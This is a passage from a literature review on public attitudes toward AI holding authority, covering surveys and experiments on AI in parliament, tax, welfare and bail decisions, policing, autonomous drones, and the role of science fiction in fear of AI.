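In a mid-March 2026 Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 American adults, a slight majority opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it, according to Birnbaum in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. News reports had already revealed that the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran, so the question was not hypothetical for some respondents.

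Selecting a target is also only part of an attack, so respondents could have imagined either a program that suggests targets to an officer or a lethal autonomous weapon. Some of the 36 percent would presumably accept the program but reject the weapon.

Opposition to AI targeting was, if anything, lower than opposition to AI parole decisions, even though a targeting mistake could be far worse. The two surveys covered different populations and asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but opposition may also depend on who would suffer from a mistake. In the British Science Association's 2016 poll, 62 percent would not trust robots to fly commercial aircraft, while 45 percent wanted robots to fly unmanned military aircraft. Respondents could imagine themselves as passengers on a commercial aircraft, whereas an unmanned one carries nobody. As Robohub complained at the time, the association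 hadn't linked to the full survey, and wanting a robot to do a job isn't the exact opposite of not trusting it to. "Unmanned" aircraft may also have a human pilot on the ground.

### Algorithms in parliament

The strongest evidence that people would accept machines in power concerns politicians. In January 2019, IE University polled 2,500 European adults (Bischof, 2019). One in four preferred AI to politicians for important decisions about running their country, as did one in three in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom (IE University, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, 2019). In the same survey, 56 percent worried that robots would take over most human jobs.

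Two years later the university announced that one in two Europeans wanted to "replace national MPs with robots". According to NBC Washington, the researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Fifty-one percent of Europeans were in favor. Support reached 66 percent in Spain and 59 percent in Italy, but 69 percent of British respondents were opposed. Outside Europe, 75 percent of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60 percent of Americans opposed it.

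The headline goes well beyond the question, which was about giving some of the seats to an AI, with human members in the rest, and didn't involve robots. The question also combines two proposals, cutting the number of politicians and giving their seats to an AI. Someone who just wants fewer politicians could say yes without caring much about the AI, and the answers don't show how many people did that.

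The results by country also give reason for caution. The Netherlands, Germany and the UK were the most supportive of AI decisions in 2019, but in 2021 all three had majorities against AI in parliament. British support hardly changed, at about a third in 2019 and 31 percent in 2021. Either support rose greatly elsewhere, or respondents understood the two questions differently. The second explanation seems more likely, though the pandemic came between the surveys and may have changed some minds.

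Some people still support delegating political choices when the question is more concrete. In the university's 2024 survey, people imagined an app that suggests candidates based on their political opinions, and 21 percent said they would trust it to vote for them. The share was 35 percent among those aged 18 to 24 but only 7 percent among British respondents.

The Global Dialogues had similar results. In the fourth round, held in 2025 with about 1,050 people, 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 percent trusted elected officials to do so, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. Thirty-eight percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

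The Collective Intelligence Project's own summaries overstate these results. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* says that 58 percent trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. But 58 percent is the share who trust chatbots, and some of them may trust their representatives just as much. The two totals show only that between 30 and 58 percent trust chatbots but not their representatives. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says that the global public "consistently reported" that AI could decide better than representatives, although most participants in the fourth round did not agree. It also reports that agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds in 2025, but agreement was 36.6 percent in the ninth round, so the rise doesn't seem to have continued.

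The participants are also unusual. In the ninth round, the organizers recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 67 percent were under 35. People who do online tasks for money are probably more comfortable with chatbots than other people are.

### Trust in machines or distrust of politicians

Diego Rubio, who directed the center behind IE University's 2019 survey, said the answers probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. Oscar Jonsson, who worked on the university's 2021 survey, gave a similar explanation, telling CNBC that belief in democracy had been declining for decades.

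In surveys by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, 37 percent of people report high or moderately high trust in their national legislature. That share stayed about the same on average between 2021 and 2025, according to the OECD's *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* (2026). The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* reports that 40 percent believe elected officials "do not care about people like me." Since most people don't trust their legislature much, they can prefer a chatbot to it without having much confidence in the chatbot.

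Most people in the OECD's 2025 survey were also skeptical of AI in the public sector, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*. If Europeans simply trusted machines, they should be more willing to let one process their tax returns than make their laws.

The ninth Global Dialogue offers the best evidence on what people want instead. Although 36.6 percent said AI could make better decisions than elected representatives, only 3.7 percent chose having an AI decide for them as the best way to handle community decisions, and 8.4 percent chose having a human decide for them. Half chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they make the decision themselves. Many of those who rate AI above politicians seem to mainly want more say themselves.

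But the 3.7 percent probably understates how much people would delegate, because respondents could choose an attractive alternative. When the same project offered a choice between a long in-person meeting and an AI that quickly applies existing rules, 33 percent preferred the AI. People may give machines power to save time, without having decided that machines should govern.

Distrust of politicians doesn't fully explain support for AI in parliament. China has no competitively elected national parliament, so the 75 percent there who liked the idea were hardly reacting to politicians they had voted for. More than 60 percent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 also liked it, compared with a minority of those over 55, and familiarity with technology could explain that difference at least as well as disappointment with democracy. Surveys could test the role of distrust more fairly by offering respondents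 several replacements for politicians, such as randomly chosen citizens, or by checking whether the people who want AI in parliament are the ones who distrust parliament most. The published results from these surveys include neither test.

In the Global Dialogues, 55 percent of respondents trusted AI chatbots, but about 34 percent trusted AI companies. Somebody would have to build and maintain an AI legislator, and voters who welcomed it as a way to avoid politicians might not like its owners any better than politicians.

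### What officials think

Horowitz and Kahn also asked the local officials they surveyed about other uses of AI, including several that involve public authority. The figures below are net support, the share in favor minus the share against.

| Use of AI | Net support |
|---|---|
| Planning for natural disasters | +45 |
| Surveillance of military targets | +38 |
| Surveillance of criminal suspects | +20 |
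| Responding to 911 calls | +18 |
| Use of military force | −12 |
| Hiring and promotion of local officials | −25 |
| Monitoring the general population for illegal behavior | −27 |
| Decisions about prison sentences | −32 |

Officials, like the public, are most opposed to AI where it would punish people. They were 50 points more favorable to AI that watches military targets than to AI in the use of force. They supported AI surveillance of suspects but opposed using it on everyone. Officials who used AI tended to support more of these uses, though they were not clearly more supportive of AI in prison sentencing or military force.

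Researchers describe public opinion on AI in criminal justice very differently. Horowitz and Kahn cite a survey of 14,000 internet users around the world in which opposition to AI was highest for criminal justice. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) cites other surveys in which Americans were optimistic about its use there. The results may differ because the first survey's respondents were thinking of AI in sentencing, while the others were thinking of AI in investigating suspects.

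Officials were also notably unenthusiastic about AI that would choose or promote officials. The same self-interest may explain why, in Taiwan, the 58 soldiers, civil servants and teachers in the sample averaged 6.3 on the 15-point acceptance scale, compared with 7.9 for everyone else. People who work in public offices also know better than most what the work involves, which could also explain their views.

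Public servants look more enthusiastic about AI in IE University's 2024 survey. Nearly all of them accepted it for matching job seekers and managing traffic, and 74 percent accepted it for welfare decisions, compared with 59 percent of citizens. They were almost as opposed as everyone else to using it for parole decisions (62 percent). They were much less keen on seeking citizens' approval before using AI, and 45.5 percent said governments need not do so. But judging by the percentages, only about 45 people answered. They came from the network of Apolitical, an online community for public servants, so they may be unusually interested in new technology.

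Hatz and colleagues surveyed larger groups of elected local officials in the United States, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Across both surveys, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, and 53 percent expected it to threaten American democracy. These worries are close to the concern that people in power will use machines against others, and these officials hold some of that power themselves. Fifty-five percent supported stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions.

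Between the two surveys, ChatGPT was released and officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Support rose more among Republicans (43 to 68 percent) than among Democrats (75 to 84 percent). The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. The researchers can't rule out other causes, but no other event that year seems likely to have changed officials' minds about AI so much.

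Fifty-two percent of these officials said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 percent said they were. Most (57 percent) also thought it unlikely that they would have to make such decisions in the next few years, although cities such as Boston had already adopted policies on how their own departments use AI.

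## Experiments on what makes people accept or reject machine authority

Surveys show that people resist machines more in some public jobs than in others, but parole decisions, police patrols and tax returns differ in so many ways that researchers can rarely tell why from the answers. Survey experiments can separate the possible causes, for example by describing the same tax office to everyone but telling some people that a computer checks the returns and others that a person does.

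### Delegating decisions to a machine

Economists and political scientists use principal-agent theory to study delegation. When a homeowner hires a builder, for example, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The builder usually knows more about building and does much of the work while the homeowner is out, but she can protect herself by inspecting the work, hiring someone else or suing. Democratic government is a chain of similar arrangements, in which voters delegate to politicians, politicians to officials, and officials increasingly to software.

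Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that giving official decisions to AI weakens all of these protections. A benefits office has what they call an assessability problem if its staff can't work out why the software refused someone. It has a dependency problem if the caseworkers who used to decide have left and the office can't take the work back. It has a contestability problem if people who receive a wrong decision have no practical way to challenge it.

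The theory doesn't fit AI perfectly. It usually assumes that agents have interests of their own, so the principal has to keep them from slacking or cheating. Benefits software has no such interests, but the researchers say biased training data and badly chosen objectives can still pull its decisions away from what the government intended. Their argument is therefore about the decisions machines make in government roles, and it holds even if no machine ever seeks power.

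They also expect the problems to grow if the software works well, which they call "failure by success". An office with good software will use it for more tasks and let more caseworkers go, which makes it harder to check the software or manage without it. Citizens may welcome quicker payments at first and notice the loss of control only later.

Whether citizens notice depends on their perceived control, the sense that they can still influence and reverse the decisions that govern them. The researchers measured the loss of this sense by asking people how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, that their country is losing control over important government decisions and that "anonymous forces" beyond their control decide things that affect their lives. They then averaged the two answers.

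### A British test with tax, welfare and bail

Wuttke and colleagues recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through the survey website Prolific, in proportions that matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. They dropped three who failed both attention checks, which left 1,198. Everyone read three scenarios in random order, one about tax, one about welfare benefits and one about bail, and had to stay on each one for at least 30 seconds. Respondents saw one of five versions of each scenario, chosen at random.

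In the human version of the tax scenario, trained officials check every return by hand, which is slow and leads to occasional mistakes. In the version with only benefits, an AI system checks each return in seconds and catches misplaced decimal points, so refunds arrive sooner and the office saves money. The other three versions repeat that description and add a paragraph about a problem:

- **Dependency:** The tax office has laid off many auditors. When the system makes systematic errors with self-employed people, nobody left has the expertise to find the cause.
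- **Contestability:** Officials still sign every assessment, but they have far too many to read. The AI also handles the first objection, and a taxpayer reaches a human reviewer only by going to court.
- **Assessability:** The manufacturer keeps the system's criteria secret, so nobody can check whether it favors wealthy taxpayers.

After each scenario, respondents rated their trust in government and their sense of lost control. The averages below combine all three topics. For the three versions with a problem, the trust figures are the average in the human version plus the estimated effects.

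| Version | Trust in government (1–7) | Sense of lost control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

When the scenario described only the benefits, trust in government rose by half a point, but people also felt slightly less in control. They apparently thought the government would work better but citizens would have less influence over it. When the scenario included any of the three problems, trust fell below its level in the human version and the sense of lost control rose by more than a point.

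The increase in trust is partly due to how the researchers described human officials. They described welfare officials who take four to six weeks to process a standard application and are sometimes inconsistent, and judges who suffer from fatigue and bias. Describing a well-run human office would have made the comparison a harder test for the AI. Even when the AI's benefits were described, trust in it stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

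The results for welfare were weaker than the combined averages suggest. The sense of lost control rose by 0.23 points in the benefits-only version, and trust fell in the dependency and contestability versions, but each of these changes could be due to chance. Welfare had the largest gain in trust from the benefits (0.67 points, compared with 0.41 for tax and 0.38 for bail), perhaps because its human version was so bleak.

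### What the British results can and can't show

The researchers told respondents about the problems, so the experiment doesn't show that people would think of them on their own. The benefits-only version is the best guide to unprompted reactions because it mentions no risk. It raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points. Adding the dependency problem brought the total rise to 1.29 points, so most of the effect came from being told that something had gone wrong.

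The experiment also does not show how much of the reaction was to AI. Readers might have felt just as powerless if the government had given the same work to a private contractor whose staff kept their criteria secret and ignored objections, but no version described humans behaving that way. The fairest conclusion is that people dislike unaccountable authority, and that a story about AI can easily convince them that they face it.

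The wording of one version of the tax scenario may have made the effect larger, but it can't have mattered much. The contestability version describes an "anonymous machine" making the important decisions, and respondents then rated a statement about "anonymous forces". The dependency and assessability versions don't use the word "anonymous", and their effects were slightly larger.

It is also unclear which of the three problems bothers people most. When the researchers pretested the texts on 301 other people, each text conveyed all three problems to some extent, not just the intended one. For example, readers of the contestability text were almost as likely as readers of the assessability text to say that government decisions are hard to scrutinize. This isn't surprising, since the contestability text mentions staff cuts and the dependency text says the system's decisions may be "non-transparent".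 Readers seem to have reacted to a general impression that nobody can correct the government.

Respondents also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. After the human version, 45.4 percent wanted more. This fell to 23 percent after the benefits-only version, possibly because the imagined government already used as much AI as they wanted. When a scenario included one of the problems, between 65.6 and 70.5 percent wanted less. Based on the models in the paper's appendix, about 55 percent wanted more AI for welfare after the human version, compared with 45 percent for tax and 32 percent for bail. People in the European surveys were also most reluctant where someone's freedom was at stake.

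The paper also gives 45.4 percent as the share of people in the human version whose sense of lost control was above the midpoint, compared with 81.6 percent in the dependency version. The 45.4 percent matches the share who wanted more AI, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Neither share appears in the appendix, but its models imply that about 44 percent wanted more AI, which supports that figure. The lost-control share is plausible given an average of 4.14, but the appendix isn't enough to confirm it.

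"Failure by success" remains a prediction, because respondents read about advantages and problems within a few minutes, whereas the theory is about citizens who enjoy the advantages for years and discover the problems gradually. By the time they notice the problems, some might be so used to quick refunds that they would put up with a system they can't challenge.

### The institution behind the machine

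The British researchers changed what the software did and left the institution alone. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, did nearly the opposite. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they asked 4,198 American adults about a law enforcement agency that was considering an AI tool. They varied three details at random, which made eight versions:

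- The agency was either the local sheriff's office or the FBI.
- The tool either predicted where crime was likely or reviewed cases for misconduct by officers.
- The agency either admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully, or the text didn't mention the subject.

In every version, critics warned that such systems may make errors and violate privacy. Respondents then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they supported the plan and trusted the agency to use the tool responsibly. They also said whether they would pay more taxes for the tool and share their own data to improve it.

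The agency made the clearest difference. Trust was 0.27 points higher for the sheriff than for the FBI, and people were also more willing to give tax money and data. About 42 percent of those who read about the FBI strongly opposed giving them, compared with 35 percent of those who read about the sheriff. But average support for the plans was slightly below neutral for both agencies, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, a difference that could be due to chance.

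Schiff and colleagues attribute the preference to closeness, since local officers and residents know each other. Local voters can also remove most sheriffs at the next election, which would give them more control over how sheriffs use AI. Party sympathies probably matter more than either. Republicans trusted the sheriff's use of AI much more than the FBI's (by 0.64 points), while strong Democrats trusted it slightly less. Most sheriffs are Republicans, and electoral control doesn't explain the party difference, because strong Democrats have the same vote for sheriff as anyone else. The experiment had no version without AI, so Republicans may trust sheriffs more in everything they do.

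Whether the AI watched the public or the police made no overall difference. The researchers had expected people to prefer software that catches police misconduct, given the protests over police violence. Republicans leaned toward predictive policing and Democrats toward monitoring officers, but Democrats viewed both more favorably than Republicans did, even though they felt less warmly toward the police. Democrats may have expected software to be less biased than officers. Compared with other respondents, Black respondents were somewhat less supportive of predictive policing relative to software that monitors officers, but the difference was barely significant and didn't extend to trust or to sharing data.

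The agency's admission that it lacked expertise had no effect. This is discouraging for anyone worried about machines making bad decisions in government, because an agency that doesn't understand its software is unlikely to notice when the software is wrong. But the admission was mildly worded, and the same sentence said that the agency hoped to have the necessary expertise in future. Some readers may also have taken the admission as a sign of honesty.

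Between July 2020 and April 2021, Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, asked Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the people in charge of an institution to do what is best for society. Each person answered one question. To isolate the effect of AI on trust, some respondents read only the institution's name, such as "American police precincts", and others read that it uses "Artificial Intelligence systems".

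| Institution | Trust, no mention of AI | Trust when it uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 |

The police lost the most trust, 0.8 points, and dropped below the midpoint of the scale. Since the question was about the people in charge, the drop may reflect fear of police leaders with powerful tools at least as much as doubts about the tools. But some of the loss has nothing to do with machines, because trust also fell by 0.51 points when police precincts used implicit bias training, a course meant to make officers aware of unconscious prejudice. People may take the mention of any controversial measure as a hint that the institution has a problem or is following a fashion.

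Government agencies gained a little trust when they used AI. Collins and Jones suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. The four averages fit this idea fairly well. They span 1.48 points without AI and only 0.78 with it, as if people had partly averaged their opinion of the institution with a middling opinion of AI. Such averaging can help an institution with a poor reputation and is likely to hurt a trusted one. This explanation is only a guess.

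Outside the United States, too, people's opinions of an institution affect how they see its AI. Biały and colleagues cite a 2024 study in Thailand in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government. They also describe a 2023 online experiment in Belgium in which general information about ethical AI did little to increase trust or to build support for government projects. Existing trust in government and concern about privacy predicted people's answers better. A government that people distrust will probably not win them over by publishing principles for its algorithms.

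### AI that assists and AI that replaces

Political decisions, unlike tax returns, often have no correct answer. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), Starke and Lünich tested how people judge AI that makes such decisions. In an online experiment with 572 people, they compared European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, and by politicians together with an AI system. They measured three kinds of legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a decision-maker's right to decide. Input legitimacy concerns whether citizens have a say, throughput legitimacy whether the process is fair and open, and output legitimacy whether the results are good.

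Respondents considered the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide without AI, the most democratic because it gave citizens the most say. They rated the process and the results about the same when AI assisted politicians, but they tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They thus saw a large difference between AI advising politicians and AI replacing them, though they seemed to think that even advice reduced citizens' say a little. Since they didn't rate the results as better with AI advice, a government can't assume that adding AI will make its policies more acceptable.

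Given this result, the half of Europeans who favored giving some parliamentary seats to an AI seem less like supporters of machine rule, since that proposal was closer to the mixed arrangement than to AI alone. A German survey described in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* also found general skepticism about AI in politics. People more committed to liberal democracy supported AI less, but only for high-level politics. They may think a machine can take over routine administration without displacing voters.

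A human role reassures people less when they learn that it is nominal. In the contestability version of the British tax scenario, an official still signs every assessment, but respondents reported a far greater sense of lost control than in the human version. Even a real role may not remove the unease. The benefits-only bail scenario, in which AI produces an initial risk score, still raised the sense of lost control by 0.43 points. Respondents may have suspected that judges would follow the score, as they do in the dependency version.

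### Weapons that choose their own targets

Experiments on weapons raise the same issues in a setting where a mistake can kill. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 article in the journal *Security Studies*, reports an experiment with 999 American adults in June 2022. They read that a United Nations force was fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria and had found a suspected training camp in a village. Respondents said whether they preferred the commander to strike with a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot picks the target, or an autonomous drone, whose software picks it.

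When the scenario gave no information about accuracy, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. Other versions included figures for each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. When the risks were equal, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone roughly doubled. When the remote-controlled drone's risk was slightly higher, the odds rose about tenfold again, and a much higher risk made little further difference.

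Odds are the share of people who choose something divided by the share who don't. From a starting point of 7 percent, these changes in odds mean that roughly 13 percent choose the autonomous drone when the risks are equal, 60 percent when it is slightly safer, and 65 percent when it is much safer. These percentages are approximate because the models also adjust for respondents' age, politics and other characteristics.

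Many people had evidently assumed that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents put its risk of misidentifying civilians at around 55 percent on average, compared with around 37 percent for the piloted drone. But accuracy doesn't explain all of the opposition. When the risks were equal, most people still wanted a human pilot, and about a third still did when a pilot was much more likely to kill civilians.

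The experiment also tested whether people worry that nobody would answer for a machine's mistakes. One group read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this made no significant difference. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports that in another survey, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those people were no less likely to prefer one. Respondents who explained their choice in their own words rarely mentioned responsibility, and many doubted that software could tell a civilian from a fighter.

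Another common objection is that it is undignified for a machine to kill a human, however accurate it is. A month after presenting the drone scenario, the researchers asked 836 of the same people about human dignity, including their reaction to an imaginary machine that carries out executions, and compared the answers with their earlier choice of drone. They found limited evidence that people who cared more about dignity were less likely to prefer the autonomous drone. Some other attitude could explain the link, because the researchers measured concern for dignity but didn't vary dignity in the scenario.

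Opinion polls give a different picture of people's reasons. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, 66 percent of those who opposed autonomous weapons said the weapons would cross a moral line, and only 42 percent worried about technical failures. In the experiment, however, information about errors changed far more answers than anything else the researchers tested. Someone may sincerely object in principle to killing by machine and still choose the machine when the alternative kills more civilians, but a poll won't show this if it doesn't mention those civilians.

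An earlier experiment by Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the survey of US local officials, had similar results. According to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, he found that opposition to autonomous weapons weakened substantially when they were more useful militarily than the alternatives. Both experiments suggest that opposition could fade if the weapons became demonstrably better, which is a problem for campaigners who cite public opposition as a reason for a permanent ban.

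But the experiment is weaker evidence about support for autonomous weapons in general. Respondents had to choose one of the two drones and couldn't call off the strike, so someone who opposed both still counted as preferring one. The American respondents were also unlikely to imagine themselves in the Nigerian village, and they might weigh accuracy differently if the drone belonged to their local police.

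### Rules for police and military AI

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested what rules people want for AI rather than whether they accept its decisions. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between pairs of proposals whose features the researchers had combined at random. Over many choices, this shows how much each feature matters.

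Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, left regulation to either governments or technology companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it put safety ahead of innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. This preference was nearly as strong for AI in the workplace as for AI in policing and war. It was weakest in China, where the result could have been due to chance. The preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally.

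Respondents preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies for policing and war, but had no clear preference for the workplace. They also favored international rules, especially for war, although Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

Government regulation does little to stop a government from abusing its own AI. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't offer a choice between, for example, the interior ministry and an independent court, so their results don't show whether people who prefer "government" regulation would trust the police to supervise their own AI. The opposition to private control at least suggests that most people don't want technology companies to write the rules for armed machines.

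### Causes that recur and results that conflict

In nearly every study of the question, people's opinion of an institution affects how they judge its AI, but the effect of AI on trust varies. It raised trust in government in the British experiment and, slightly, in the American one, but sharply reduced trust in the police. The information people received may explain part of this difference. The British researchers listed the benefits of AI, even for bail, whereas Collins and Jones said only that the police use it and left people to imagine how. A police department that could show fewer wrongful arrests might lose much less trust.

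Accuracy seems to matter a lot for drones and much less for criminal sentences. A small advantage in accuracy persuaded most Americans to choose the autonomous drone, but most participants in the ninth Global Dialogue said AI should never set criminal sentences, even if it were more accurate than humans. This is probably partly because the number of civilians killed is a fairly clear measure of error in a drone strike, while people disagree about what a correct sentence is. A sentence is also a community's judgment on one of its members, and many people may want humans to make it. The method also affects the comparison, since respondents in the drone experiment had no way to answer "never".

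The results on expertise also appear to conflict. British respondents felt much less in control when a tax office had lost the experts who understood its software, yet Americans didn't react when a sheriff or the FBI admitted to lacking expertise. The British respondents read about the consequences, including errors that nobody could trace, and were told that going back was hardly possible. The Americans read one sentence about resources, with no mention of consequences. People may not worry about an agency's lack of expertise until someone explains the possible consequences, which officials rarely do unprompted.

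Similarly, promising that officers would answer for civilian deaths didn't make the autonomous drone more acceptable, while losing a workable appeal strongly affected British respondents. These results suggest that people care more about being able to correct a decision than about having someone to blame. An appeal can reverse a tax assessment, and respondents might need one someday, but punishing an officer doesn't help someone the drone has already killed. However, the British study only tested taking appeals away, and it described staff cuts in the same paragraph, which may also have affected the responses. Testing whether appeals make AI more acceptable would require adding a good appeal process to a system that people already dislike.

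Most of these experiments also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, including those on police AI, trust in American institutions, the European Union and drones. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that acceptance of AI has since fallen, based on two rounds of a survey about decisions such as loans, medical diagnoses and the release of prisoners. Respondents were told not to think of superhuman systems like Skynet from the *Terminator* films, so fear of a takeover probably doesn't explain the decline. The older experiments may still be right about what makes people more or less willing to accept a machine's authority, but the average levels of trust and support they measured are probably out of date.

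## Films, news and other sources of the fear

Hardly anyone has met a robot official or police officer, yet most people in these surveys and experiments could give an opinion of one within minutes. People usually blame films for the fear, but news coverage, warnings from people who build AI, and ordinary experience of governments and companies could also cause it. The evidence is much better for some of these sources than for others.

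### What people picture

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel and weighted the answers to represent the population. Eighty-five percent had heard of AI, and 622 people said how they would describe it to a friend. Of those, 42 percent gave a plausible description, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25 percent mentioned robots. These percentages exclude people who hadn't heard of AI or didn't answer, so only about a quarter of the whole sample gave a plausible description. Some wrote only "scary" or "creepy". Cave and colleagues suggest that picturing AI with a body may lead people to worry about armed robots more than about biased software.

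Americans gave similar answers in March 2020, when Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). "Robots" came up in 554 answers. Only 56 people, about 3 percent, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world, and 39 mentioned surveillance or Big Brother. Far more people say they are worried when a pollster describes such dangers, so many seem to recognize the fear of a takeover even though few think of it first.

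The British respondents also rated eight short statements about what AI might do, four meant as hopes and four as fears, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). They separately rated how likely each statement was to come true. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited, and applies the same cutoff to the likelihood ratings.

| AI might... | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
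|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Transform medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Make us over-reliant and replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Suit us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
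| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Only the statements about an easier life and a longer life raised more excitement than concern, and the difference for a longer life was small. Concern about smarter weapons was twice as common as excitement, although the statement described them as strengthening "our" military. Cave and colleagues suggest that people may not see the military as theirs or may object to machines choosing whom to kill.

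The researchers call the statement about more powerful computers "Uprising", but respondents never saw that word. Some may have imagined a revolt and others just very fast computers. None of the eight statements described a machine deciding about benefits or bail, so the survey is better evidence about fear of a takeover than about fear of robot officials.

### A survey of American fears

In May 2015, 1,541 American adults answered the Chapman Survey of American Fears, an annual survey covering fears from crime to natural disasters. In four questions about robots and AI, they rated their fear from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). One question was about robots that decide and act for themselves, another about robots taking over human jobs, a third about AI in general, and the last about people relying on AI to get work done. The answers were so strongly correlated (Cronbach's alpha was 0.93)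 that the researchers who analyzed them treated fear of robots and fear of AI as a single fear.

They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers. Forty-four percent fell into a group that was not afraid, 30 percent were slightly afraid, 16.5 percent were afraid and 9.5 percent were very afraid. The last two groups make up the roughly 26 percent with heightened fear. The paper also gives a simpler breakdown of the scores that adds up to 107 percent, so at least one figure in that breakdown must be wrong, but the 26 percent comes from the latent class analysis.

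Women, older people, and people with less education or income were slightly more afraid, though these characteristics together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in fear. Other fears were better predictors. Fear of robots and AI correlated with fear of drones (0.36), loneliness (0.25) and unemployment (0.23). A separate analysis of Chapman data in Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs and Suffer Anxiety* also links fear of robots to fear of losing work.

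The link with unemployment is partly explained by the survey itself, because one of the four questions was about robots taking people's jobs. Some people also report more fear of nearly everything, which would produce a correlation between any two fears on the list. None of the questions mentioned governments, police or power, so the 26 percent figure doesn't measure the share of Americans who fear robots in authority. A later survey of 1,151 adults took a better approach by measuring fear of a machine revolt separately from fear of losing one's job.

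Journalists were less careful with the Chapman results. The headline of Nextgov's *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (2015) suggests killer machines, but the robot fear the article mentions is that robots will replace the workforce.

### Why a link with science fiction proves little

In the Chapman data, people who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid of robots and AI (a correlation of 0.06). Adding science fiction viewing to the statistical model explained a further 0.4 percent of the differences in fear between people. The question also covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so someone who watched a lot of vampire series would have counted as a heavy viewer of science fiction.

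Even a much stronger correlation would not show that films cause fear. People who already find robots unsettling may enjoy films about them, or something else, such as a general interest in disasters, could lead to both the fear and the viewing. The direction of the link also varies between surveys. In a 2024 survey of 1,015 Americans, heavier viewers of science fiction were more supportive of technology for uploading human minds to computers.

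Brewer and colleagues ran a better test by interviewing 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later. Overall, frequent viewers of science fiction had not become more negative about AI, although they should have if the genre made people more hostile to it. Viewing was associated with a slightly more negative change among people who often talked about technology with friends and family, and a slightly more positive one among people who followed technology news. The method could also miss earlier effects, since someone who has watched robot films since childhood may have formed an opinion long before the first interview.

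### Experiments on killer robots

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether reminders of science fiction affect opinion on autonomous weapons, in an experiment they describe in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of several hit films and series they had seen, including some with killer robots. Half were asked this before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half were asked afterward. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

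Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that people supported a ban campaign just as much when its name contained "killer robots" as when the question referred to fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that campaigners were drawing on an existing concern rather than creating one.

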